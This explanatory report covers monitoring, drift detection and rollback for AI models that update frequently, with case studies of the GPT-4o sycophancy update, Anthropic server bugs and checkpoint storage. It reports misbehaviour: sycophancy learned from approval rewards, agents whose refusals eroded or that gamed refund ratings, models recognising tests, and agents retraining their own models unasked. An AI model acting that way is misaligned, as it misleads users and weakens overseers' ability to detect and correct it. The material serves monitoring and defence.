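More traffic does not make slow feedback arrive sooner. A customer can press thumbs-down within seconds, but may not learn that the assistant gave wrong refund advice until the next bank statement comes. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after its release. If the weights had been updated every five hours, about 100 newer versions would have appeared by day 21. Someone who complained on day 10 could have used any of 48 versions, and the complaint alone would not identify the faulty one.

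Metrics that cover long periods cause similar confusion. In an example from Google, a team judges a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour, and blames it for errors that occurred before it started. The share of customers who return within a week can't measure a version that was in use for only five hours. Anthropic had the same difficulty in spring 2026. Three changes to Claude Code had started on different dates and affected different users, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

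An operator could train every few hours but release only one checkpoint a week. This would leave time for a proper test, but most of the training data would come from an outdated version, which is what Cursor's short cycle is meant to prevent. An operator can't do this if the model updates while it serves, because 43,000 conversations would cover many different sets of weights.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

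According to OpenAI, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

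A small shift in weighting can do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.7. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the reward, the honest reply gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and the flattering one gets 0.54, so training favours honesty. If the main signal counts for 70 percent, the honest reply gets 0.54 and the flattering one 0.56, so training favours flattery.

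*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the version it released. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and compared these in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

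Some expert testers found the update slightly off, but accounts differ on what they reported. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said that this team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than its account suggests.

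No test result supported the warning, because OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI's published model guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release. The company decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions.

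### Four days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, a day before it reached everyone. Users complained right away that the model was calling them geniuses. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) as a stopgap. This reduced much of the harm quickly because it needed no new weights. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

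The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had no version that was both free of the fault and as capable as it wanted. It withdrew HH, the April update, within days, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people through the spring and summer.

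### Why a larger test would not have helped

The A/B test failed because it measured what users liked, and they liked the fault, so adding more users would not have helped. Suppose users preferred HH's reply in 52 percent of side-by-side comparisons, partly because it flattered them. Detecting that preference with 80 percent power would take about 4,900 comparisons, and a million would only make OpenAI more certain that it should release the model.

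The test was also too similar to the training, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both in the reward and as one of the results it checked in the A/B test. Daily use was another doubtful sign of a better model. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them.

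GPT-4o was not learning while it served users, and OpenAI still had the previous version when it needed it. The incident is therefore evidence about training on user approval and choosing metrics, but it provides little evidence about whether operators could detect or undo a fault in a model that changes during use. It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, since neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

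Canary releases may still be able to detect sycophancy. A grader could have compared how often HH and GG flattered people in the same A/B test. OpenAI made this kind of measurement for its next main model.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

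- give expert testers' impressions more weight
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, is the clearest evidence that the company kept one of these promises. It reports results for sycophancy, the metric missing in April. On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

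These numbers are less independent than they look, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which would tend to improve the model's results on similar tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong commentary, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that this kind of training may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Independent checks give some reassurance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Stanford University psychiatrists, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations.

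OpenAI also became more open about smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, gives safety results for an update that OpenAI had deployed on October 3. It compares the new version of ChatGPT's default model with the August 15 version and introduces a set of tests for emotional reliance. The results helped outsiders understand the change, but they came out too late to warn anyone about it.

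It is harder to tell whether a bad behavioural result would now stop a release. The GPT-5 card reports statistically significant regressions from GPT-4o in two kinds of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual material. OpenAI released the model anyway. It noted that an existing model performed similarly on the hate speech, judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity, and promised improvements. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that a measured regression does not automatically block a launch.

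OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure to favour the metrics that had misled it in April. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

OpenAI's later research fills only part of the gap. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for sycophancy separately. They measured a rise in emotional reliance after GPT-5.4's release and reported it alongside the forecast that had missed it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published neither a forecast nor a measured rate.

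## Watching for drift over many updates

Even if each update passes a comparison with the version it replaces, many updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the shop tests every new version of its assistant on the same 100 questions, all outside the declared scope of its updates. The first update changes the answers to questions 1 to 5, the second changes the answers to questions 6 to 10, and so on. Each version gives the same answers as its predecessor to 95 of the questions, but after the twentieth update the assistant answers every question differently from the original.

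Drift is the accumulated change in behaviour relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the last version the shop fully evaluated. The shop would notice drift only if it also put the questions to this reference model.

### How small changes add up

Usama and Qadir prove an upper limit on drift. If the reference and the latest version decide a query differently, at least one update in between must have changed the decision on that query. The share of decisions that differ therefore can't exceed the shares that the individual updates changed, added together:

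drift after T updates ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T.

Here ℓ₁ is the share of traffic on which the first update changed a decision outside its declared scope. The drift covers only queries outside every update's declared scope.

If each update may change 5 percent of out-of-scope decisions, the permitted changes add up to 100 percent after 20 updates, and the limit no longer rules out any amount of total drift. An operator that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor does, reaches that point in just over four days. With a 1 percent limit, it would take about three weeks. Much stricter limits are not feasible on ordinary servers, because even an unchanged model gives different answers on about 1 percent of multiple-choice decisions when run again.

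The sum is the worst case, which drift reaches only if every update changes different queries. If each of 20 updates changed a random 5 percent of decisions, 36 percent would never have changed (0.95^20), and some of the others would have returned to the original answer. Real updates overlap more. Usama and Qadir compared pairs of different updates and found that, of the out-of-scope decisions changed by either update, 15 to 35 percent were changed by both, compared with the 4 to 12 percent expected by chance. Updates tend to disturb the same borderline queries, which limits the total drift but means that users who send those queries see repeated changes.

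They also measured drift over four successive updates, covering medicine, law, the rule for filing news, and a set of edited facts. Without anchoring (the training penalty for moving away from the incumbent), the 7-billion-weight Qwen model differed from the original after all four updates on 19.0 percent of decisions outside their scopes, and the 8-billion-weight Llama model on 41.1 percent. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3 and 5.8 percent. The order of the updates also mattered. When Qwen learned the news rule first, drift without anchoring peaked at 56.3 percent. Four updates are few compared with a week of Cursor's releases, and the team did not repeat this test on its held-back queries.

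Keeping the original model as a reference can give a tighter limit on total drift. In the same experiment, adding up the certified limits for the four anchored updates guaranteed only that drift was below 12.0 percent for Qwen and 17.6 percent for Llama. Comparing the final version directly with the original lowered those limits to 5.2 and 6.8 percent.

A direct comparison can also reveal changes that are too small to see one at a time. If each update changes 0.3 percent of decisions, its effect is smaller than the noise from running the same model twice. After 33 updates, or about a week at one every five hours, the total could be nearly 10 percent, which would stand out clearly.

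The operator still has to compare each version with its predecessor, because comparing the latest version with the reference shows how far the model has moved but not which update moved it. The comparison with the reference can also miss temporary faults. If one update makes the assistant promise refunds after 60 days and the next corrects this, the latest version agrees with the reference, although customers received wrong answers in between.

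The guarantee covers less traffic as updates accumulate, because it excludes each update's declared scope. The four updates in the experiment declared 18.4, 11.1, 8.9 and 2.2 percent of the traffic, so by the end the limit on drift did not cover roughly 41 percent of queries, which the operator needs to test separately. The guarantee also weakens when users start asking different things. If some out-of-scope queries become up to twice as common as they were in the audit, the certified share of changed decisions can double.

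Eventually, the operator will want to evaluate the latest version fully and make it the new reference. The operator should keep the old reference too, since a series of references can drift just as a series of updates can.

### How safety training wears away

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can unintentionally weaken this behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this in agents that improve themselves. They call it "misevolution" when self-improvement leads to unplanned behaviour that is undesirable or harmful.

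One of their experiments used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them, and trains on the results. The team ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen models with 7 billion weights each. Every ten steps, they gave the models harmful requests from a standard test and recorded the share of safe responses, which fell gradually. The team reports that safety declined even when a model's self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

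Some of these were base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants, so their decline is weaker evidence about commercial products. But the team also found a decline in a Llama assistant with 70 billion weights after it trained on planning tasks in generated environments. After training itself, a smaller agent that operates a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

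A short round of safety training after self-improvement only partly repaired the damage. It raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-improvement.

Harmless training does not always have such a large effect. Usama and Qadir gave 720 unsafe requests to models before and after the medical update, which used ordinary exam questions. Only 1.4 to 2.1 percent of the decisions to refuse or comply changed, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 percent when they ran an unchanged model again. The two studies differ in their models, data, training methods and test requests, so an operator can't tell from them which kinds of training are safe and has to measure refusals for its own updates.

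Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

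Because the educational dataset also contained insecure code, a program that screened training data only for security flaws could not have told it from the harmful one. A coding product that learns from accepted suggestions might also collect insecure code, but mixed with secure code. Betley and colleagues chose insecure examples on purpose, so their result doesn't show how likely the effect is in such a product.

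### Drift without any change to the weights

Safety can decline in a system whose weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model solve programming problems for three rounds and keep notes on strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful programs. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests. With them, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the request called for. Refusals fell by much more than successful attacks rose, so an operator should track both.

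When the team told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, refusals rose to 66.9 percent and successful attacks fell to 13.1 percent. This instruction is easy to add, but the agent was still far less safe than it had been without notes.

In another of their experiments, which resembles the shop's refund problem, a customer-service agent stored its past cases and the ratings it received. The team gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds of simulated conversation. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. With only ten queries, each answer moved the result by ten percentage points, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But the regular tests narrowed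 the search for the cause to ten rounds of logs.

The team wrote 40 cases with misleading histories of past success to test whether other models would make similar mistakes. In one case, an agent that had earned good ratings by reassuring patients suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that harmed the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the stored histories, none of the models did so. Because the team designed the histories to mislead, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

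Even a change to the steps around a model can make an agent less safe. Software that automatically redesigned a coding agent's procedure settled on having the model write three solutions and then combining them. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

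Comparing only the weights would show no difference in any of these cases, so the operator's reference also has to include the notes, instructions, tools and procedures that the evaluated model used.

### A plan for monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 87 papers and three workshops with officials, companies and researchers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs consistently, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. Obstacles in the first area include detecting drift, setting a baseline and finding correct answers to compare with. The survey collects expert opinion and does not test any monitoring method.

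A frozen reference model helps with two of these obstacles. It provides a baseline, and it lets the operator detect a change without knowing which answer is correct. The table shows five kinds of measurement that an operator could combine with the reference model.

| What the operator measures | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to fixed test prompts | Changes in behaviour that somebody chose to test | New kinds of request, and faults hidden by training on the prompts |
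| A random sample of live conversations | Problems with what users currently ask | Rare faults |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Weaker safety training, or excessive caution | Other kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery |
| User reports | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Faults that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Activity inside the model | A shift towards a known trait | Traits that nobody has learned to measure |

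Fixed test prompts are useful only while they stay out of the training data, and in a system that learns from live use, they can easily get in. If the operator sends the prompts through the live service, the service records them along with customers' requests, and the next update may train on them. An engineer may also respond to a failed test by adding similar examples to the training data. The model then improves on the test without improving on other requests of the same kind.

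To keep the model from learning the test prompts, the operator can mark test traffic so that the training program discards it, keep the prompts private, and regularly write new ones. New prompts are useful immediately because the operator can also run them on the reference model for comparison. Suppose the reference model refuses 97 of 100 harmful prompts in both the old set and a new one, while the latest version refuses 99 of the old prompts but only 85 of the new ones. The latest version has probably learned the old prompts.

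Choosing between candidates can also spoil a test set, though more slowly, even if no test prompt enters the training data. With four candidates for each update, some will do well on the test queries by luck, and the operator will tend to pick them. Usama and Qadir show that a certificate based on reused queries remains valid if the operator divides the permitted chance of error by the number of possible histories, which after ten updates is 4^10, or about a million. In the simplest case, with a 5 percent limit and no changed decisions, this correction requires about 30 extra queries per update. Using fresh traffic each time avoids it.

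Models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently during it, as Rao and colleagues also report. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary requests, and the operator should check them against live conversations.

**Live conversations** change when either the users or the model changes. After Christmas, the shop's customers may ask harder refund questions, so the share of bad answers could double without any change to the assistant. To tell which changed, the shop can have the reference model answer a sample of the new questions. If the reference model also does worse, the questions have become harder. If only the latest version does worse, the update is the more likely cause. A related difficulty, raised at the NIST workshops, is that people change their behaviour as they get used to an AI system.

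Engineers also need permission to read the conversations. Participants in the workshops were unsure how to balance users' privacy against the need to see what a system is doing. One partial solution is to ask users for consent when they report a problem, but conversations collected this way aren't a random sample.

**Refusal** tests need two sets of prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. The second set should contain harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Repeated comparison with the reference is especially useful here. Suppose the reference complies with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests and each update adds one more. A single update's effect would be indistinguishable from chance, but after 33 updates the model would comply with 43, a difference that chance would almost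 never produce.

**User reports** are uneven evidence because, according to one workshop participant, people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. The operator can make reports more useful by recording which model version produced each answer and whether the answer drew on stored notes.

**Measurements inside the model** may reveal a change that is still rare in its answers. One such measurement uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as flattery. To find the vector for flattery, researchers average the activations for flattering replies and subtract the average for plain ones.

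For example, suppose a layer had two activations, averaging 3 and 1 for flattering replies and 1 and 1 for plain ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation differs between the two kinds of reply. If that activation averages 1.2 when the reference version answers the test prompts and 1.8 when the latest version does, the model has moved 0.6 toward flattery, which is 30 percent of the distance between plain and flattering replies. An operator could calculate this for every update with little computation.

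The measurement works only for traits somebody has thought of. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so it might not have had a persona vector for sycophancy either. After many updates, the direction may stop matching the trait, and the operator would have to recalculate it. Training the model to score well on the measurement would be risky, since it might learn to flatter people in a way the measurement misses. A business that rents a model from a developer usually can't make these measurements because it has no access to the activations.

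Rao and colleagues list how often to run these checks as an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" An operator with a five-hour update cycle could run the fixed prompts, refusal tests and internal measurements on every version, and check live conversations and new prompts every day. It could repeat the full evaluation whenever drift from the reference exceeded a preset limit. The service agent experiment suggests also testing after unusual events, such as a very large refund. Abbas and colleagues propose that operators publish a measure of drift between updates alongside figures for cost and reliability.

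### Telling a changed model from a faulty server

When answers get worse, the cause may be the software or hardware that runs the model. The operator can check by running the same prompts on both the reference weights and the latest weights, using both the live servers and a separate set known to work. If the reference weights do worse on the live servers than on the separate ones, the problem is in the live servers. If the latest weights do worse than the reference on both sets of servers, the weights are the likely cause. If only the latest weights on the live servers fail, the problem comes from combining those weights with those servers.

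Three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 without changing its weights show what server faults look like from outside. Anthropic's account of them suggests several signs that a fault is in the servers rather than in the model's weights.

One clue that a fault lies outside the weights is that the same model behaves differently in different places. The routing bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At its peak, it affected 16 percent of requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18 percent on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. A fault in the weights would have affected all three to a similar degree. The bug also affected some users much more than others, because a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while others saw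 nothing unusual.

Another clue that the cause lies outside the weights is that several models with different weights fail at once. On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not Claude on other companies' platforms. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

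The remaining bug was harder to recognise because it depended on both the model and the server. To choose the next word quickly, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround for a different problem had been hiding this fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. A single successful repeat therefore does not rule out a server fault of this kind.

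Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that matched the same pattern, and the company reversed the change there on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model too as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

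A complete record of changes might have shortened the search. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers. Engineers did not immediately connect the two, because the change looked routine. An operator's record should therefore include changes to routing, settings and compilers as well as new weights.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system. These tests have to start many new sessions, because a test that keeps its session may reach the same healthy server every time. When 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, as at the start of the routing bug, about 370 independent sessions are needed for a 95 percent chance of reaching one of them. The tests must also be sensitive enough to detect the fault once they reach a wrong server. The company says it has developed evaluations that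 better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

Frequent updates would make this kind of diagnosis harder, because the date complaints began would fit many possible causes. Running the reference model regularly on the live servers would help, because its weights stay fixed while the main model's change. If the reference model starts producing Thai characters, an update to the main model can't be the cause.

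Live training could also turn a server fault into a lasting change in the model. If a faulty server inserts the wrong word and the customer rejects the answer, the training program may treat the answer as the model's own choice and adjust the weights accordingly. Repairing the server would not reverse that adjustment. The operator would also have to find the records the server corrupted, remove them from the training data, and decide what to do about every version already trained on them.

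## Going back to an earlier version

An operator can return users only to a version it has saved, and the weights are one part of that version. If the operator restores last week's weights but keeps this week's instructions, stored notes and serving software, users get an untested combination. Whether a rollback works depends largely on what the operator recorded before anything went wrong.

### What to save with each version

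For a model that learns from live use, the operator would need the following.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The weights that answer users, with a checksum | The operator cannot return to this version |
| Adapters, and the version each one fits | An adapter may run on weights that don't match it |
| Optimizer state (the training program's running averages) | Training continues differently from how it would have |
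| Training records, their order, random seeds and the reward formula | Nobody can repeat the update or leave out a faulty part |
| Instructions, tools and stored notes | The old weights receive text meant for a newer version |
| Serving software and settings | The same weights may give different answers |
| Test prompts, with this version's answers | Nobody can confirm that the old behaviour is back |

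The optimizer state matters because most training programs keep a running average of recent adjustments to each weight and use it to calculate the next one. Two copies of a model with identical weights can give identical answers, but if their running averages differ, the next update will make their weights differ, even if both train on the same data.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether a detailed enough record makes it possible to repeat training exactly with some examples left out. The system logs 32 bytes for each small batch of examples, including the random seed, the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move) and the update the batch belongs to. A separate list gives the order of the examples. The system went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the training from there without the chosen examples. The result matched, bit for bit, a separate run in which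 those examples had no influence. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights and trained on a single processor, so the test doesn't show that the method works across the many chips that a trillion-weight model needs.

If the training program averages over a batch of four examples, removing one raises the influence of each of the others from a quarter to a third. The system therefore adds up the examples' contributions instead. It also skips any update that has no examples left, because the running averages alone could still change the weights. An operator can't add such a log to a model that has already trained without one.

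Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, propose recording decisions as well, with a note for each release on what changed in the data and training goals, which regressions the tests found, and who approved the release. Their paper is a survey and does not test this procedure. They found that companies rarely explain in public documents how they decide whether to release an update.

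### How much storage this takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An operator that saves it every five hours makes 1,752 copies a year, which take up about 1,750 terabytes.

Each copy mostly repeats the previous one. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a 30-billion-weight Qwen model before and after successive reinforcement learning updates. About 0.6 percent of the weights changed when each was stored in two bytes, and only 0.0655 percent changed when each was stored in one.

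*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The usual two-byte format cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but a typical training step moves it by about 0.000003. The training program adds up these small movements in a more precise copy, so the two-byte weight used to answer users changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

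The operator can save just the positions of the weights that changed and their new values. A program can then rebuild a version exactly by overwriting those positions in the previous version. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method to cut a 14-gigabyte transfer to 140 megabytes.

Storing only the differences may save less space for a five-hour update, because the update can contain many training steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which 5 to 30 percent of the weights differed between checkpoints that were further apart. Cursor's files of differences can be a twentieth the size of its full model. The table applies these figures to a model with a trillion weights.

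| What the operator saves every five hours | Each copy | One year |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 1,750 TB |
| Changes, if 30% of the weights differ | 425 GB | 745 TB |
| Changes, at a twentieth of the full size | 50 GB | 88 TB |
| Changes, if 0.0655% of the weights differ | 4 GB | 7 TB |
| An adapter with 0.4% as many weights, at two bytes each | 8 GB | 14 TB |
| The full training state | 12,000 GB | 21,000 TB |

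The 425 gigabytes consist of one bit per weight to mark whether it changed (125 gigabytes) and one byte for each of the 300 billion new values. When only 655 million weights change, listing their positions takes less space than marking every weight, at five bytes for each position and one for each new value. The adapter is small because the main model stays frozen. Cursor trains all of Composer's weights, so it can't save space this way.

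A version saved as a set of changes can't be restored without the versions before it. Rebuilding version 39 from the original model means applying 39 sets of changes in order, and one damaged file can corrupt every later version. The changes also can't be reversed, because overwriting a weight destroys its old value. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a paper on a related method, notes that several existing systems keep an earlier full copy to create or apply the changes. An operator that saved a full copy each week would need another 52 terabytes of storage a year but would never have to apply more than 33 sets of changes.

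Saving only the changes saves little space for the training program's precise copy of the weights, since each update changes over 99 percent of its values. For a model with a trillion weights, the training state takes up 12 terabytes, at four bytes for each weight and four for each of its two running averages. Saving it weekly would take about 620 terabytes a year. The operator could then return users to any version, but to resume training exactly from that version, it would have to start from the last weekly copy before it and repeat the updates made since.

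### Carrying out the rollback

The operator should first stop the training cycle. Otherwise, the next update, built on the faulty version, could replace the restored one within five hours.

An engineer on duty should be able to start a rollback alone, because a delay may do more harm than an unnecessary return to a version that has already passed its tests. Software can start a rollback automatically when a version crashes or responds slowly, but a person usually needs to judge problems such as flattery or bad refund advice. Releasing a new version afterwards should require the normal approval.

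Saved versions help the operator find which update caused a fault. If the original model is sound and version 55 is faulty, the operator first tests version 27. If that version is sound, the fault came later, and the operator tests version 41 next. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough to find the first faulty version. The search works only if the fault persisted once it appeared and the test can reliably detect it. Reliably detecting a rare fault may take thousands of conversations per version.

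The operator then loads the chosen version with that version's instructions, adapters and software, and the router moves users to it in stages. This rollout can go faster than a canary release, since the operator already knows the current version is faulty. The speed also depends on whether spare servers have the old weights loaded. If not, the operator has to reload its servers a few at a time to keep the service running. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

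Servers often store intermediate calculations from conversations in progress, and the operator has to discard them during a rollback because they came from the withdrawn weights. The faulty model's replies also remain in the conversation text, which the restored model takes as input. If the faulty model wrongly gave a customer a refund limit of 60 days, the restored model may repeat it.

To confirm that the old behaviour is back, the operator checks every server's weights against the saved checksum. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, found that AI agents can retrain and replace the models they run on without anyone asking them to, which is another reason to verify checkpoints. A matching checksum doesn't show that the instructions and software are also the old ones, so the operator repeats the saved test prompts and compares the answers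 with the originals. A few answers will differ by chance, as they do when an unchanged model runs twice. If 10 percent of the multiple-choice answers differ, some part of the system probably doesn't match the old version. The operator should also sample live conversations for the fault that prompted the rollback.

### A faulty reward at update 40

Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every five hours on customers' reactions. In update 40, an engineer changes the reward so that a conversation counts as a success whenever the customer says thank you. Customers thank the assistant when it promises them refunds, so it learns to promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The staff notice the problem 75 hours after version 40 went into service, at update 55. By then, 16 updates have used the faulty reward. Jiang and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual damage, where an error that is negligible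 in one training cycle grows over many.

The shop can restore version 39, which quickly stops the false promises but discards everything the assistant learned in the 16 later updates, such as how to answer questions about a new product. It also undoes any corrections those updates made. If update 48 stopped the assistant from giving dangerous advice about electrical repairs, version 39 will give that advice again.

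The shop could instead go back to version 39, correct the reward and repeat the 16 updates. It can repeat update 40 from its existing records, because version 39 wrote those replies and the shop can score them again. But the records for update 41 contain replies from the faulty version 40. The corrected version 40 would answer differently, and nobody has recorded how customers react to its answers. The shop would have to put it into service and spend another 75 hours collecting new reactions for the remaining 15 updates. For a model that learns from reactions to its own replies, retraining therefore comes close to restoring the old version and learning again.

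Exact repetition is more useful when the training data doesn't depend on the model, as with a fixed collection of documents. How much training must be repeated then depends on when the bad examples appeared, because the program must restart from a point before the earliest one. If 99 bad examples are scattered at random, the earliest comes on average 1 percent of the way through the training, so the program has to repeat nearly all of it. The experiments with exact repetition confirmed that scattered deletions can require this much repetition.

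The shop's remaining option is to patch forward by keeping version 55, correcting the reward and continuing to train. This preserves the useful lessons, but customers will keep receiving false promises until training removes the habit, and nobody can predict how long that will take. If the assistant now promises a refund in 95 of every 100 cases where it should refuse, only five of those cases contain a correct refusal for the new reward to reinforce.

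A new instruction can suppress the habit sooner. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, which suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

In most cases, the shop should restore version 39 immediately, correct the reward and resume training from there. It should keep version 55 only for study. Patching forward is better if version 39 has a worse fault than the one the shop is trying to remove.

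### How logs bring the fault back

Restoring the weights leaves the faulty versions' replies in the training data. Suppose the shop trains each update on the past week's records, and when the staff notice the fault, those records come from 33 versions, 16 of them faulty. If the faulty versions made a false promise in 20 percent of their replies on average and the earlier ones in 2 percent, about 11 percent of the week's replies contain one. An update that trains the restored model to imitate these replies would show it false promises at more than five times version 39's rate. Selecting the replies that customers liked would raise that rate further.

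OpenAI describes a similar loop in the goblin case: later training used some of the model's own replies as examples to imitate. When the company searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the others, and a filter for every animal would have removed good text.

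False refund promises are harder to filter out because they contain no unusual word. If each record includes the number of the version that wrote the reply, the shop can exclude everything written by versions 40 to 55, whether or not a reply looks wrong. The customers' opening questions are still usable, and the restored version can answer them again. Their later messages are less useful because they respond to the faulty assistant.

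The shop might also have used the records to train a model that scores replies, and an engineer might have copied some into the test suite as examples of good answers. The test suite would then mark version 39 down for correctly refusing refunds. To find these copies, the shop needs a record of where each dataset came from.

### What restored weights leave in place

Restoring earlier weights does not change the notes in external memory, which are easier to edit than weights but have to be edited separately. If version 50 wrote a note that a certain customer has 60 days to return goods, version 39 will read the note and may follow it. The shop can restore all the notes as they were before update 40, but it then loses correct notes from the past three days, such as a customer's new address. If each note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the shop can remove only the suspect ones.

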